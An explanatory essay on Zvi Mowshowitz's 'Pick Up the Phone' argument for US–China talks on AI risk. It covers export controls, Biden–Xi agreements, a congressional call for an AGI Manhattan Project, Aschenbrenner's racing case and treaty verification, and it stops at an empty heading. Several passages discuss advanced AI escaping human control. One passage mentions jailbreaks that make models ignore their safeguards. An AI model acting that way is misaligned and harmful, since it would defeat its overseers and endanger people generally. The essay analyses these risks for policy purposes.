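# "Pick Up the Phone": Zvi Mowshowitz's Case for US–China Talks on AI

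## The slogan and how Mowshowitz uses it

"Pick Up the Phone" is a recurring heading and catchphrase in *Don't Worry About the Vase*, a newsletter by the American writer Zvi Mowshowitz. He uses it to argue that the United States should talk to China about the dangers of advanced AI before deciding that an arms race between them is unavoidable. The phone call is mostly a figure of speech, and the proposed caller is the president in some passages and anyone who knows how a Chinese regulator works in others.

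Mowshowitz, a former professional player of the card game Magic: The Gathering, publishes a numbered roundup of AI news every week, along with several other posts. In the show notes to The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*, a podcast episode with Mowshowitz as guest, the hosts count "five-plus long posts a week" and call them the nearest thing the field has to a running chronicle. A roundup usually has between twenty and thirty-odd sections, many with recurring headings such as "They Took Our Jobs" for employment and "The Quest for Sane Regulations" for legislation. Thanking readers at Thanksgiving in *AI #196*, Mowshowitz (2026) described the work as being trusted to "curate and bring this information to you." That description is fair, because much of each issue consists of other people's posts, quoted at length with a few lines of comment underneath. A section called "Pick Up the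 Phone" can therefore contain more of somebody else's opinion than of Mowshowitz's.

### Some terms

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best people in every field. In practice, people use both terms more loosely. OpenAI defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work," a definition Mowshowitz quoted in *AI #38* in November 2023. A year later, a US congressional commission on China wanted AI that "would usurp the sharpest human minds at every task," which is close to superintelligence. Two people who both want America to "get to AGI first" may therefore mean quite different things. The meaning of "superintelligence" has since become less clear too. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence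 dialogue and incident channel* that Trump and Xi agreed to call AI itself "super intelligence," so the title of the dialogue they set up that year refers to AI in general.

In an AI arms race, as in most arms races, each government would fear that the other will gain a decisive advantage, in this case from AGI or superintelligence. Each would therefore speed up and drop precautions that slow it down, which the other would take as proof that its fear was justified. Race-minded commentators, the writers and officials who think the US must put speed first and reach AGI or superintelligence before China, generally believe this process has already begun. They closely track the capability gap, the number of months by which the best Chinese models trail the best American ones.

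To keep that gap open, the US has mainly used export controls, which limit the sale of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China. The US government sets technical thresholds, and chips below them can still be sold to Chinese buyers, so manufacturers have an incentive to design chips that fall just below. By November 2023, the American chipmaker Nvidia had done this for the second time, with three new chips for the Chinese market.

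### "Someone Picked up the Phone," November 2023

Mowshowitz covered those Nvidia chips in the same issue as a section titled "Someone Picked up the Phone. Biden and Xi make a deal." He is slightly more cautious in the issue's opening line, where he calls it "somewhat of a deal."

"Somewhat" was about right. Biden and Xi had agreed that their governments would hold formal talks on AI, but Carnegie Endowment (2023) called this a modest deliverable because neither side had made clear what form the talks would take or what they would cover. In the White House readout, the leaders "affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems" through talks. The Chinese statement was vaguer and listed AI with counter-narcotics and other matters on which the two countries should cooperate. Julian Gewirtz, senior director for China on Biden's National Security Council, recalled in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump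 to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that the administration pushed hard to put AI safety on the agenda when the presidents met, and that Beijing's first response was cold. The promised talks amounted to one session in Geneva in May 2024, which was still the only official dialogue on AI between the two countries when Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* appeared two years later.

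Mowshowitz meanwhile wanted Washington to be tougher on the chips. Nvidia "seems to think this is a game," he wrote, and "more blunt measures seem necessary." He considered it America's failure if the US could not give the company sufficient reason to keep such chips out of China. In the same issue, then, he welcomed a deal with Xi and called for tighter limits on Chinese computing power, and he evidently saw no conflict between the two. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long argued that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, made the connection explicit in a post that Mowshowitz quoted. Yudkowsky wanted these chips confined to a few monitored data centers, under an international treaty that would give every signatory, including China, the same access. Mowshowitz did not adopt that proposal himself.

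### Asking what China is doing, November 2024

Mowshowitz uses the phrase most in *AI #91*, from November 2024, where it is the heading of two sections and appears twice more in the text. The first of these four uses is almost an aside.

The Chinese lab DeepSeek had just released R1-Lite-Preview, a model that reasons at length, in view of the user, before it answers. DeepSeek claimed that the model matched OpenAI's o1-preview, released only about nine weeks earlier, on two mathematics benchmarks. The policy writer Dean Ball then asked China watchers whether consumers in China could use the new model. He understood that Chinese regulators had to approve language models before release, so if the model was already available there, DeepSeek had presumably finished and submitted it at least a month earlier.

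Mowshowitz wrote "Pick Up the Phone everyone" and added that if the model really was a month old, DeepSeek had replicated o1 even faster than it looked.

The quip has a serious point. Taking a month off the nine weeks leaves about five, so nearly half of the apparent gap depended on a point of Chinese administrative procedure that any DeepSeek employee could have clarified. Mowshowitz also cautioned that the new model might not match o1-preview in practice. He had found that Chinese models often have impressive benchmark numbers, and few people had yet tried this one, so Americans also did not know how good the model was.

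Ball's inference also rested on a premise that turns out to be shaky, which Mowshowitz discussed later in the issue, in the first of the two sections called "Pick Up the Phone." He reported that experts who ought to know seemed to disagree about whether China's rules for generative AI require a developer to get approval or merely to register. Technically a developer only has to register, but the authorities may refuse the registration if the model does not meet the safety requirements. The developer then fixes the problems and tries again. A registration that officials can refuse is hard to distinguish from a license, and how hard depends on how often they refuse and how long they take, which the text of the rules doesn't specify. Mowshowitz said that the new regime was more restrictive than the old one, but did not say by how much.

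The earlier evidence suggested that companies needed government approval to release a model. When the rules came out in 2023, the newsletter *AISN #15* ranked them among the strictest in the world. It quoted Helen Toner, then a director at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, on the "pretty significant set of responsibilities" they imposed. It also noted that even Baidu, one of China's largest technology companies, was still waiting for the government's permission to release its chatbot. No large language model was publicly available in China at the time. Baidu later released its chatbot, and the show notes to The Cognitive Revolution's *Inside China's AI Ecosystem* list it among the models that people can try without a Chinese SIM card. But the regulator could have relaxed its requirements after 2023, so Baidu's wait does not show what DeepSeek had to do in the autumn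 of 2024.

A familiar argument against American safety rules is that Chinese labs face nothing comparable. Yet more than a year after China's rules appeared, specialists could not agree on whether a Chinese lab needed permission to release a chatbot. If Americans were that unsure about published regulations, they had reason to be cautious about claiming to know Beijing's intentions.

Mowshowitz used the phrase in roughly the same way in his response to the congressional commission, which had called for a Manhattan Project-like program to reach AGI. "This is the 'missile gap' once more," he wrote. "We need to Pick Up the Phone." The missile gap was a belief, widespread in Washington in the late 1950s, that the Soviet Union was well ahead in long-range missiles. The United States was actually ahead, and it had sped up its own missile program partly because of this mistaken belief.

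### The nuclear statement

The other section called "Pick Up the Phone" is about the meeting in Lima on November 16, 2024, where Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also said that both countries should develop military AI cautiously, given the risks. Mowshowitz took the news from a social media post by the commentator Mario Nawfal, who described it as the first public pledge of its kind between the two countries.

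The pledge covered only the decision to use the weapons. It left out the early-warning and intelligence systems that would inform that decision, where AI could do a good deal of harm even if a human made the final choice. The leaders signed no treaty and set up no way for either side to check that the other was keeping its word. Biden also had only about two months left in office.

Yudkowsky was still pleased, despite his pessimism. "China is perfectly capable of seeing our common interest in not going extinct," he wrote in a post that Mowshowitz reproduced, and he accused AI executives who claimed otherwise of doing so to escape regulation. He granted that the statement was symbolic but called it "extremely important" because the two governments now agreed in principle on "not going extinct in the dumbest ways," even if they had yet to identify the worst dangers. He thanked everyone on either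 side who had worked on it.

Mowshowitz was slightly less enthusiastic. His section opens with "It's a beginning?" He wrote that this was "definitely a symbolic gesture, but yes I do consider it important," because it showed that agreement was possible: "You can pick up the phone. You can reach agreements." He suggested that next time the two sides might try something "a bit more impactful, and keep building."

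The example is evidence against the flat claim that Beijing will never agree to anything about AI. It is much weaker evidence about whether Beijing or Washington would accept a limit that required a sacrifice, because neither government had shown any wish to let software launch its missiles. Mowshowitz's phrasing is consistent with this, since he treated the pledge as a first step whose value would depend on later ones. A first step that requires no sacrifice is about what one would expect from two governments that distrust each other.

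### Two demands

Mowshowitz did not define the slogan in any of these passages, but his use of it suggests he was asking for two things. The first is to find out, rather than guess, what the other side is doing and thinking, including whether a model has been through review, what a regulation requires in practice, and whether China is racing at all. The second is to seek agreements, starting with small ones that both sides can accept before moving to larger ones.

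A person could accept the first demand and reject the second. Asking questions carries little risk, and even a government committed to racing benefits from an accurate estimate of its opponent. An agreement is riskier because one side may cheat, and a government that holds back in good faith can lose ground to one that does not. The nuclear statement is evidence for the second demand, but the confusion over DeepSeek supports only the first.

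Neither demand requires the US to give up its advantages, and Mowshowitz has not suggested that it should. *AI #91* also discusses Dean Ball's list of policy proposals. The last several items include maintaining export controls, and Mowshowitz commented, "Seems right, I have no notes here." This attitude had changed little two years later. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz (2026) discussed new AI-driven advances in breaking cryptography and warned that some of what AI learns to do may have terrifying consequences, and that the danger would be worse if American companies' closed models did not have a large lead.

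Mowshowitz does not use the heading in every issue. It is missing from #125, #165 and *AI #196* (November 26, 2026). In #196, the China news appears under "But China," which he lists with the line "Dan Wang expects China to issue the smackdown on AI." The new title sounds like a weary imitation of the objection people raise whenever anyone proposes slowing down. "Pick Up the Phone" was always meant to answer that objection, more than any particular Chinese policy.

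## The argument for talking first

People who raise that objection often hear any proposal for an agreement as a call for America to stop alone. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue in the newsletter Astral Codex Ten, one speaker keeps asking for negotiations toward a mutual, enforceable pause, and the other keeps answering that China would destroy a country that paused by itself.

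Mowshowitz's own case for negotiating is scattered across his newsletter, mostly in comments on other people's posts. Put in order, it has five parts, some of which he says more plainly than others:

1. If people lose control of advanced AI, both countries suffer. Mowshowitz says this more or less outright.
2. China's government can see that, so the two countries have an interest in common. Yudkowsky says this in the post Mowshowitz reproduced. Mowshowitz himself says only that agreement is possible.
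3. Declaring a race makes the other side race. Mowshowitz implies this, and quotes someone who says it.
4. Asking costs little. This is a reconstruction from the way he uses the slogan.
5. Small agreements make larger ones possible. Mowshowitz says this about the nuclear statement of 2024.

In *AI #91*, Mowshowitz called it existentially risky to build things "smarter and universally more capable than you" that anyone can copy and modify. He added that if AI is going to decide military power, people should ask whether humans will remain in control before asking which nation will be ahead. In July 2025 he wrote that he expects such systems to go badly for people unless someone deliberately prevents it, which is "hard, especially without coordination." He was writing about humans in general, and his reasoning applies whichever country builds the system.

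The common interest is harder to establish, because a shared danger only brings two governments together if both believe in it. If Beijing thinks loss of control is a remote worry, an American proposal to slow down will look like an attempt to freeze the American lead. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, find a common interest in the balance of power, which doesn't require anyone to fear extinction. In the version of their essay on the LawAI site, they argue that both countries would be better off getting "transformative AI," systems that could guarantee military and economic dominance, at the same time, because neither would then have to fear the other's monopoly. They admit that arranging this is the difficult part, and propose a laboratory that the two governments would run together. Mowshowitz's case does not depend on this argument.

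A post on the AI Impacts blog makes the case for asking more directly than Mowshowitz does. It notes that Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei all say that AI is dangerous and that competition forces them onward, and it asks what exactly stops them from calling China's leader: "None of the CEOs have his phone number?" The question is fair, although a government that asks for talks reveals what it fears, and the other side can use them to play for time. Those drawbacks are still small next to the harm of an unnecessary arms race.

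### The commission's Manhattan Project

In November 2024, an official American body came close to declaring the race. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to report on what trade with China means for national security, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This was the first of 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 members voted to approve.

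The commission wanted Congress to fund multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies. It also wanted the secretary of defense to give the AI industry's supplies a "DX rating," which marks a program as a top national priority. Dean Ball explained that this would put the government first in line for chips and data center services. He thought it could amount to a command economy if used aggressively.

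The program's goal was unclear. The commission first asked for systems "as good as or better than" humans, then for AI that beats the sharpest minds at everything. A system could easily meet the first standard and not the second, so Congress would not have known when the program had succeeded.

Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, justified the urgency by telling Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI." The journalist Garrison Lovely looked for evidence in the full report, which has 793 pages and 344 endnotes. He found only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in passages recommending that America race to build it. The commission documented the Chinese Communist Party's long-standing wish to lead the world in AI, but Lovely pointed out that this is different from deliberately trying to build AGI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher who often talks to Chinese AI experts, also said he knew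 of no evidence for Helberg's claim.

In fairness to Helberg, the commission receives classified briefings and can put what it learns in a classified annex, so its members may have known more than they printed. Lovely's search shows that the commission asked for an enormous public program without making a public case for it, though this does not prove that China wasn't racing.

Ball, whose conviction against such a project was only "lightly held," was annoyed by the same thing. He counted "0 tradeoffs weighed" and "0 attempts at persuasion." The report had a detailed section on competition in AI, yet as far as he could tell it never mentioned AGI outside the recommendation. He suspected that some of the authors had inserted the recommendation to see how the public would react.

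Samuel Hammond, another policy writer, was more worried about the reaction in Beijing. He saw in the report the influence of Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*, which had called for a national mobilization to reach AGI first. Hammond agreed that the government should take the prospect of AGI seriously, but he thought the report "fires a starting pistol" when nobody understood how to control such systems. America was already ahead through its private companies. He argued that making AGI an explicit national security goal could lead China, if it believed it was losing, to take military action against Taiwan, where many of the world's advanced chips are made.

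Three months later, commissioner Michael Kuiken defended the recommendation in an interview with Axios (2025). AGI "seems to be the direction that everyone is headed," he said, and it was critical for the United States to be the first mover. His premise is weaker than Helberg's because it doesn't assume a Chinese crash program. It also makes the argument hard to disprove, because a country can be headed toward AGI at almost any speed.

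Mowshowitz told his readers not to read too much into the report. The commissioners were not senior people, the proposal was a long way from policy, and a real Manhattan Project would have been secret. He was bothered by the attempt to make a race respectable with "zero mention of any downside risks." If America publicly started one, he was "not optimistic about that path," and he doubted the country could carry it out. He allowed that the United States "might end up forced into doing The Project," but he objected to doing it prematurely.

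### What went wrong in the missile gap

Intelligence estimates from the period offer a check on Mowshowitz's comparison with the missile gap. In August 1958, American intelligence judged that Soviet industry could field 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960, and perhaps 500 by 1962 at the latest. By the summer of 1961, the agencies disagreed about how many launchers already existed. According to a document in the U.S. State Department's historical collection, opinions ranged from "a few" to 125, and the standing estimate of 50 to 100 was "probably too high."

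In September 1961, U.S. intelligence analysts cut their estimate of the Soviet Union's intercontinental missiles to between 10 and 25 and predicted that the number would not rise much in the following months. The new estimate appears in the same collection as the U.S. State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). Air Force intelligence dissented and estimated about 50. The United States had nearly 60 intercontinental missiles of its own, and later research put the true Soviet figure as low as four.

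The mistake was to assume that the Soviet Union was building as many missiles as it could. The September estimate concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of their cumbersome first missiles and wait for a better design. Helberg's claim has the same weakness if it rests on China's wish to lead in AI, because a country can want to lead without having decided to build AGI as fast as possible.

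But a phone call would not have settled whether there was a missile gap. The Soviet government wanted to look strong, and American analysts noted that its propaganda had "assiduously cultivated an image of great ICBM strength." Khrushchev would have exaggerated that strength to anyone who called him in 1959. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) likewise describes the Soviets as doing "all in their power" to deny America the data it sought. Satellite photographs settled the question. The episode therefore supports finding out before racing, which was half of what Mowshowitz wanted, but it suggests that asking the other side is not always a good way to find out.

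Mowshowitz returned to the comparison in May 2025 in *Fighting Obvious Nonsense About AI Diffusion*, which attacked a newspaper essay by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Selina Xu. They had written that China was "at parity or pulling ahead" in several technologies, notably at the AI frontier, and had cited a DeepSeek model as the best of its kind "by some benchmarks." Under the heading "China and the AI Missile Gap," Mowshowitz (2025) replied that by some benchmarks one can show pretty much anything. The parallel is closer here because the dispute was about who was ahead, while Helberg's claim was about intentions, which satellites cannot verify.

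### When talking can work

A small example shows what talks would have to change. Two governments each choose whether to hold back or race, without knowing what the other will do. The table gives the value of each outcome to the government making the choice. The numbers are illustrative and are not Mowshowitz's.

| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 4 | 0 |
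| **Race** | 3 or 5 | 2 |

Suppose first that racing alone is worth 3. Let *p* be one government's estimate of the chance that the other will hold back. Holding back is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Holding back is better when 4*p* > *p* + 2, which simplifies to *p* > 2/3.

A government that puts the chance at one half will race, even though it would prefer that both hold back. If talks persuade it that the chance is 70 percent, it will hold back, because the expected payoff of doing so is then 2.8, against 2.7 for racing. A report like the commission's does damage in the same situation, because announcing that America intends to race lowers *p* in Beijing and can lead a government that would have held back to race instead.

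Now suppose that racing alone is worth 5. Racing is then worth 3*p* + 2, which is more than 4*p* for any probability *p*. Even a government certain of the other's good faith would race, because 5 is more than 4. Talk alone fails here, because each side would see the other's promise only as a chance to cheat.

Enforcement can fix this. If racing always carries a penalty of 1.5, racing alone yields 3.5 and racing together yields 0.5. Holding back is then better whenever *p* is above 50 percent, a lower threshold than in the friendlier game with no penalty. But the penalty has to fall on both sides when both race. If it falls only on a government that races alone, the threshold is 80 percent. Racing also has to be detected before anyone can punish it, which is the problem of verification.

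A lot depends on whether the lone winner gets 3 or 5. Winning alone is worth little if the winner is likely to lose control of what it builds, but a great deal if it keeps control and gains lasting military dominance. Mowshowitz and the commentators who favor racing disagree about this number more than about diplomacy. Even if Washington accepts the lower figure, Beijing will race if it believes in the higher one, and America's best reply will be to race as well.

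### Talks and export controls together

Mowshowitz wants America to talk to China and also to deny it advanced chips. Some of his reasons for denying the chips are ones any China hawk would give. He thinks computing power will largely decide who leads in AI. He also argued in July 2025, when the White House was letting Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip to China, that Nvidia could sell more chips in the West than it could make, so every chip sold to China meant one fewer for the West. In *AI #165*, from April 2026, he said that chip controls would be right even if AI were a normal technology, "which it isn't."

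But he also connects the controls to survival. He wrote in July 2025 that without them, America would be worse off in its rivalry with China, and so would everyone as "humans trying to not all die." He did not explain the second claim there. One possible reason is that a China short of chips gains less from racing alone, and an America with a comfortable lead has less to fear from holding back. Thane Ruthenis, commenting on Mowshowitz's May 2025 post, suggested another reason, that Western control of the chips would make it easier to ban AGI research, either through the supply chain or in a deal with China. Ruthenis called this argument fairly solid, but would still have traded that control for a few more years before AGI.

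The controls also have a drawback, especially for someone who wants talks. alesziegler, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a joint pause requires trust, and that governments preparing for one should avoid hostile steps in anything touching AI. On this view, export controls make sense only for someone very confident that an American superintelligence would turn out well for humanity, which Mowshowitz plainly is not. A syndicated column in Jewish World Review in September 2026 reported that Chinese officials fear AI safety will become one more excuse for restrictions. In the example, the controls reduce what China gains by racing, but they also make each side less confident that the other will hold back, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

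Mowshowitz comes closest to an answer in *AI #165*, where he said he was happy that America imposed the controls in 2022 and that their indirect harms are "already priced in and can't be undone." If lost trust is among those harms, lifting the controls for nothing would give up an advantage without restoring trust. Lifting them in exchange for something is different, and Washington had apparently already done that. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the H20 sales were part of a deal to regain access to Chinese rare earths. Mowshowitz thought this a "pretty awful decision" unless the minerals really gave China that much leverage. If America can trade chips for minerals, it might also be able to trade them for limits on AI, but only if it is still withholding chips.

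### Ngo's objection

His May 2025 post began by complaining that the government was set on losing to China "in the name of winning the AI race." If winning was the priority, he wrote, America should at least "try and actually win it." The administration had just scrapped a Biden-era rule that sorted countries into tiers for access to American chips, and Mowshowitz feared that chips sold to the Gulf states and Malaysia would end up in China.

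Richard Ngo, who designed a widely taught course on AGI safety, found this bizarre. "Why is trying to actually win it the least we can do?" he asked in the comments. He thought it was the opposite of what would promote international cooperation. Ngo called the mistake "jumping down the slippery slope", in which people who foresee a bad equilibrium get so irritated by those who fail to move toward it that they start helping them get there. He compared it to his own urge to lecture a kind shopkeeper who charges less than the market price, and to a joke about an engineer who, lying under a jammed guillotine, points out what is wrong with it.

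Another commenter, orthonormal, replied that Mowshowitz was making a conditional argument. Many of his intended readers believe America should build superintelligence before China does, but they oppose strict chip rules. Mowshowitz thinks nobody should be building superintelligence soon, but he can still show these readers that their own goal requires the rules, which he supports for his own reasons.

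This is an accurate reading of the post. The sentence Ngo objected to does contain the "if", and a few lines later Mowshowitz says he disagrees with putting the race ahead of human survival. But Ngo was also asking how such language affects the people who hear it, and the reply doesn't address that. An official who already wants to race can take the advice and ignore the condition, and a reader in Beijing may do the same. Mowshowitz had made much the same complaint about the commission, saying that public talk of winning a race helps to start one. A newsletter has far less power to do that than a report to Congress, but it can still contribute.

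## The case for racing, and the replies to it

The best-known case for racing is Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, the essay whose influence Hammond saw in the commission's report. Aschenbrenner published it in June 2024, about two months after OpenAI fired him. Its chapter on China, "The Free World Must Prevail," is more careful than most arguments for racing because it explains when America should offer China a deal and on what terms.

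### Aschenbrenner's argument

Aschenbrenner begins with military power. He expects AI systems to take over AI research and improve their successors very quickly, a process known as an intelligence explosion. The resulting superintelligence would produce a century of military progress in less than a decade. He cites the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's destroyed more than 3,000 tanks and lost 31. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might suffice if progress is fast enough. Even nuclear weapons might not protect the country that is behind, because better sensors could locate its submarines and swarms of tiny drones could sabotage its missiles.

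Aschenbrenner thinks China could win such a race. He estimated that Huawei's AI chips in 2024 delivered a third to a half of the performance of Nvidia's for the same money, and that in a decade China had built roughly as much new generating capacity as the entire United States has. He also argued that American labs were so badly protected that China could steal their methods or even a finished model. He wrote that he did not know the Chinese Communist Party's intentions, but he feared that nobody could ever overthrow a dictator with superintelligence, because an army of obedient machines would not mutiny.

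His argument about safety should trouble supporters of talks the most. He accepts that people could lose control of superintelligence. In a close race, he says, neither country would dare stop to fix a problem, but a country two years ahead could "cash in" part of its lead, perhaps by delaying for six months at a critical moment.

He calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful." If a lead of a few months decides the outcome, each government will be tempted to cheat and afraid that the other is already cheating. He contrasts this with 1980s arms control, when the United States and the Soviet Union each kept so many thousands of warheads that neither could have disarmed the other by secretly building more. A treaty on superintelligence would be more like an agreement to have almost no warheads, under which a small secret program could win. This corresponds to the version of the payoff example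 in which winning alone is worth 5 and promises are useless.

Aschenbrenner would still offer China a deal, but only once it was clear that America "will decisively win." America would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on who may build it.

The promise loses its value if America waits. Aschenbrenner himself says a country with a decisive lead can disarm its rival whenever it likes, so nothing would force America to keep its word. A Chinese government that expected this would have good reason to sabotage American data centers while it still could. Aschenbrenner acknowledges this danger and hopes the offer would avert it.

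The case against a treaty rests mostly on politics, and his political forecasts have also done worse than his technical ones. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later review of the essay's predictions, finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions, and notes that Washington has loosened export controls where he expected tighter security.

### How Mowshowitz answered him

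Mowshowitz replied at length in 2024, after showing Aschenbrenner a draft and finding that they disagreed less than he had thought. He also covered an interview with Aschenbrenner in *On Dwarkesh's Podcast with Leopold Aschenbrenner*. There, Mowshowitz roughly accepted Aschenbrenner's forecast of rapid progress to argue about its consequences.

Mowshowitz agreed with Aschenbrenner that a lead in superintelligence would probably be decisive, even against nuclear weapons, and was in "violent agreement" that American labs needed much better security. They disagreed about alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Both thought that everyone loses if nobody solves it, but Mowshowitz thought it far harder than Aschenbrenner did and doubted that a lead of a year or two would give enough time to solve it. They also disagreed about whether there was any alternative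 to racing. Mowshowitz argued that if governments cared more about extinction than Aschenbrenner expected, or could find a deal that would hold, then "picking up the phone and making a deal becomes a better option."

Mowshowitz traced part of the disagreement to decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. Under causal decision theory, an agent should pick the act with the best consequences, taking everyone else's choices as given. If winning alone is the best outcome, the agent should race. Under functional decision theory, which Mowshowitz prefers, an agent should choose as though it were also deciding what every agent that reasons the same way will do. Two such agents can both hold back, because each knows that the other will reach the same answer. He complained that Aschenbrenner's way of thinking leaves no room to ask whether it is itself causing the race.

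This is a stretch as advice to governments, since Washington and Beijing have little evidence that they reason alike. A simpler version of the complaint does not need the theory. Mowshowitz thought the biggest risk in Aschenbrenner's approach, including publishing his essay, was that it would wake up both countries and bring on the crisis it described. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, develops the same charge, arguing that Aschenbrenner makes the dangerous world he describes more likely by presenting AI as a matter of national survival.

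Mowshowitz did not rule out racing. He wrote that if he were convinced the only alternative was China rushing ahead unsafely, there would be "no reasonable options," and he would look for the least bad one. He would happily have accepted Aschenbrenner's plan if he had thought its approach to safety was 90 percent likely to work, and he would have settled for substantially lower odds. So his objection to racing depends on his estimates of how hard alignment is and how likely a deal is, either of which could change.

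By 2026, Mowshowitz was no more optimistic about the first. When Dean Ball, by then at OpenAI, wrote that "even moderate prudence" would probably make things go extraordinarily well, Mowshowitz disagreed. He told The Cognitive Revolution that even if people did everything basically right, the odds of a bad outcome would remain large without a "reasonably unprecedented" degree of international cooperation.

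Aschenbrenner read what Mowshowitz said, but there are few direct replies to "Pick Up the Phone." The objections below are to talks, or to slowing down, in general.

### Would China keep its word?

After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two governments would discuss how to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors," such as terrorists and criminals. Semafor reported the views of three senators, which did not divide along party lines. James Lankford, a Republican, favored the talks. Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, was open to them but wanted details. Richard Blumenthal, also a Democrat, was "not sure that China is a trustworthy partner" and expected a dialogue to involve theft of intellectual property.

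Theft is a real problem, but talks would add little to it. If Aschenbrenner was right that security at American labs was weak, Chinese spies did not need a diplomatic channel to steal from them. Officials can also discuss a model without handing it over. Semafor mentions a report that Anthropic had refused a Chinese think tank access to its powerful new model, Mythos.

Blumenthal's doubt about trustworthiness matters more for some agreements than for others. China has its own reasons to keep dangerous models from terrorists, so an agreement to do that would require little trust. An agreement to stop training larger models would require much more, because a government that secretly kept training them might gain a decisive lead. The United States signed arms control treaties with the Soviet Union without trusting it, but American satellites could count Soviet missile silos.

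### What inspectors could check

Jeremie Harris, an AI policy analyst with a reputation as a China hawk, considers verification "very hard." But on his podcast in the summer of 2026, he said he was beginning to think that a treaty would "have to be on the table." Robert Wright explains Harris's reasoning in NonZero's *The coming US-China rapprochement*.

The Trump administration had just kept two powerful American models off the market while it assessed them. Harris thought the caution was justified, because nobody knows how to stop jailbreaks, tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards, and China was certain to find some. But if such delays became routine, American companies would slow down and China could use the time to catch up. America would then need either an enforceable treaty or a campaign to "degrade, deter, disrupt" Chinese AI by means just short of open war. A treaty that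 is very hard to verify looks more attractive when the alternative is such a campaign rather than a comfortable American lead.

How hard a treaty is to verify depends on what it limits. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), a guide for general readers, distinguishes unilateral verification methods, which one government can use alone, from bilateral ones, which need the other government's cooperation.

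Large data centers are the easiest thing for a government to detect on its own. A site that trains the most advanced models needs enormous amounts of electricity and cooling equipment, which satellites can see. Aschenbrenner expected the largest future sites to need 100 gigawatts, which would be impossible to hide. Chips are harder to track once they leave the factory, but few companies can make the most advanced ones, so inspectors could in principle count them at the factory and later confirm where they are. Smuggled chips and chips from factories that don't admit inspectors would leave gaps in the count.

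A training run is even harder to verify. From outside, a data center training a new model can look much like one running an existing model for customers. Inspectors would need trustworthy records of what the chips had computed, and the host country would suspect them of spying.

Ideas are the hardest thing to monitor. Aschenbrenner attributed at least half of AI progress to better algorithms, and thought a lab's essential recipe "could be conveyed in a one-hour call." No inspector can reliably detect such a call. As algorithms improve, a developer needs fewer chips to train a model of a given ability, so a treaty that capped computing power would have to keep lowering the cap. The cap would also miss a stolen model, which is only a large file, and any route to AGI that needs little computing power.

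A treaty could work despite some of these gaps. Inspectors would only need to catch cheating that is big enough to matter, early enough for the other government to respond. If they could find every large data center but no small ones, they would still rule out the fastest known way of breaking the agreement. Nobody knows how quickly algorithms will improve, so it is uncertain how long that protection would last.

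Verification tools take time to build, which is a reason to start before either government has decided to use them. RAND, a research institute that advises the US government, recommends roughly this. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarizes a RAND strategy that aims for both American "geopolitical advantage" and humanity's survival, and includes technology "to verify potential agreements." A government that intended to race could develop this technology without changing its plans.

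### Would Beijing use talks to slow America down?

Another worry is that China would drag out negotiations while its labs caught up, or demand advanced chips in return for taking part. The worry about chips is reasonable, because Commerce Secretary Lutnick's exchange of chips for rare earths shows that Washington will bargain over them, but it is hard to find a prominent critic who raises it.

Politicians and commentators more often attack slowing down itself. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Leavy (2026) responded with an article titled *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that America could not have a moratorium without losing its edge to China, according to a Reuters report relayed by Qi (2026) in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*. Both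 are reasonable objections to an American slowdown that China does not match, but they are much weaker objections to talks, because American labs can keep working while diplomats meet.

The objection also assumes that China will not slow down. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) describes repeatedly hearing that America should slow down but can't unless China does, and that China won't. Many of the people who told him this began with "Now, I'm not a China expert, but…" Thompson, a journalist, spent two weeks calling and emailing a dozen China experts, which is almost literally what Mowshowitz calls for in the first of his two demands.

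Beijing has the reverse suspicion. Amodei's essay also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's commerce ministry objected. The Chinese experts quoted by Qi in the state-run *Global Times* said that Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate are trying to contain China. That claim serves the Chinese government's interests, but it is understandable, since the plan asks American companies to slow down voluntarily while using an embargo to slow Chinese ones.

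Peter Salib, who co-wrote the proposal for a joint laboratory, treats chips as something to bargain with openly. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that America should therefore be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI development to get a deal that restrains both countries. On this view, a Chinese request for chips is an ordinary opening bid, and America can refuse it or ask for something of equal value in return.

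### Does a lead have to come first?

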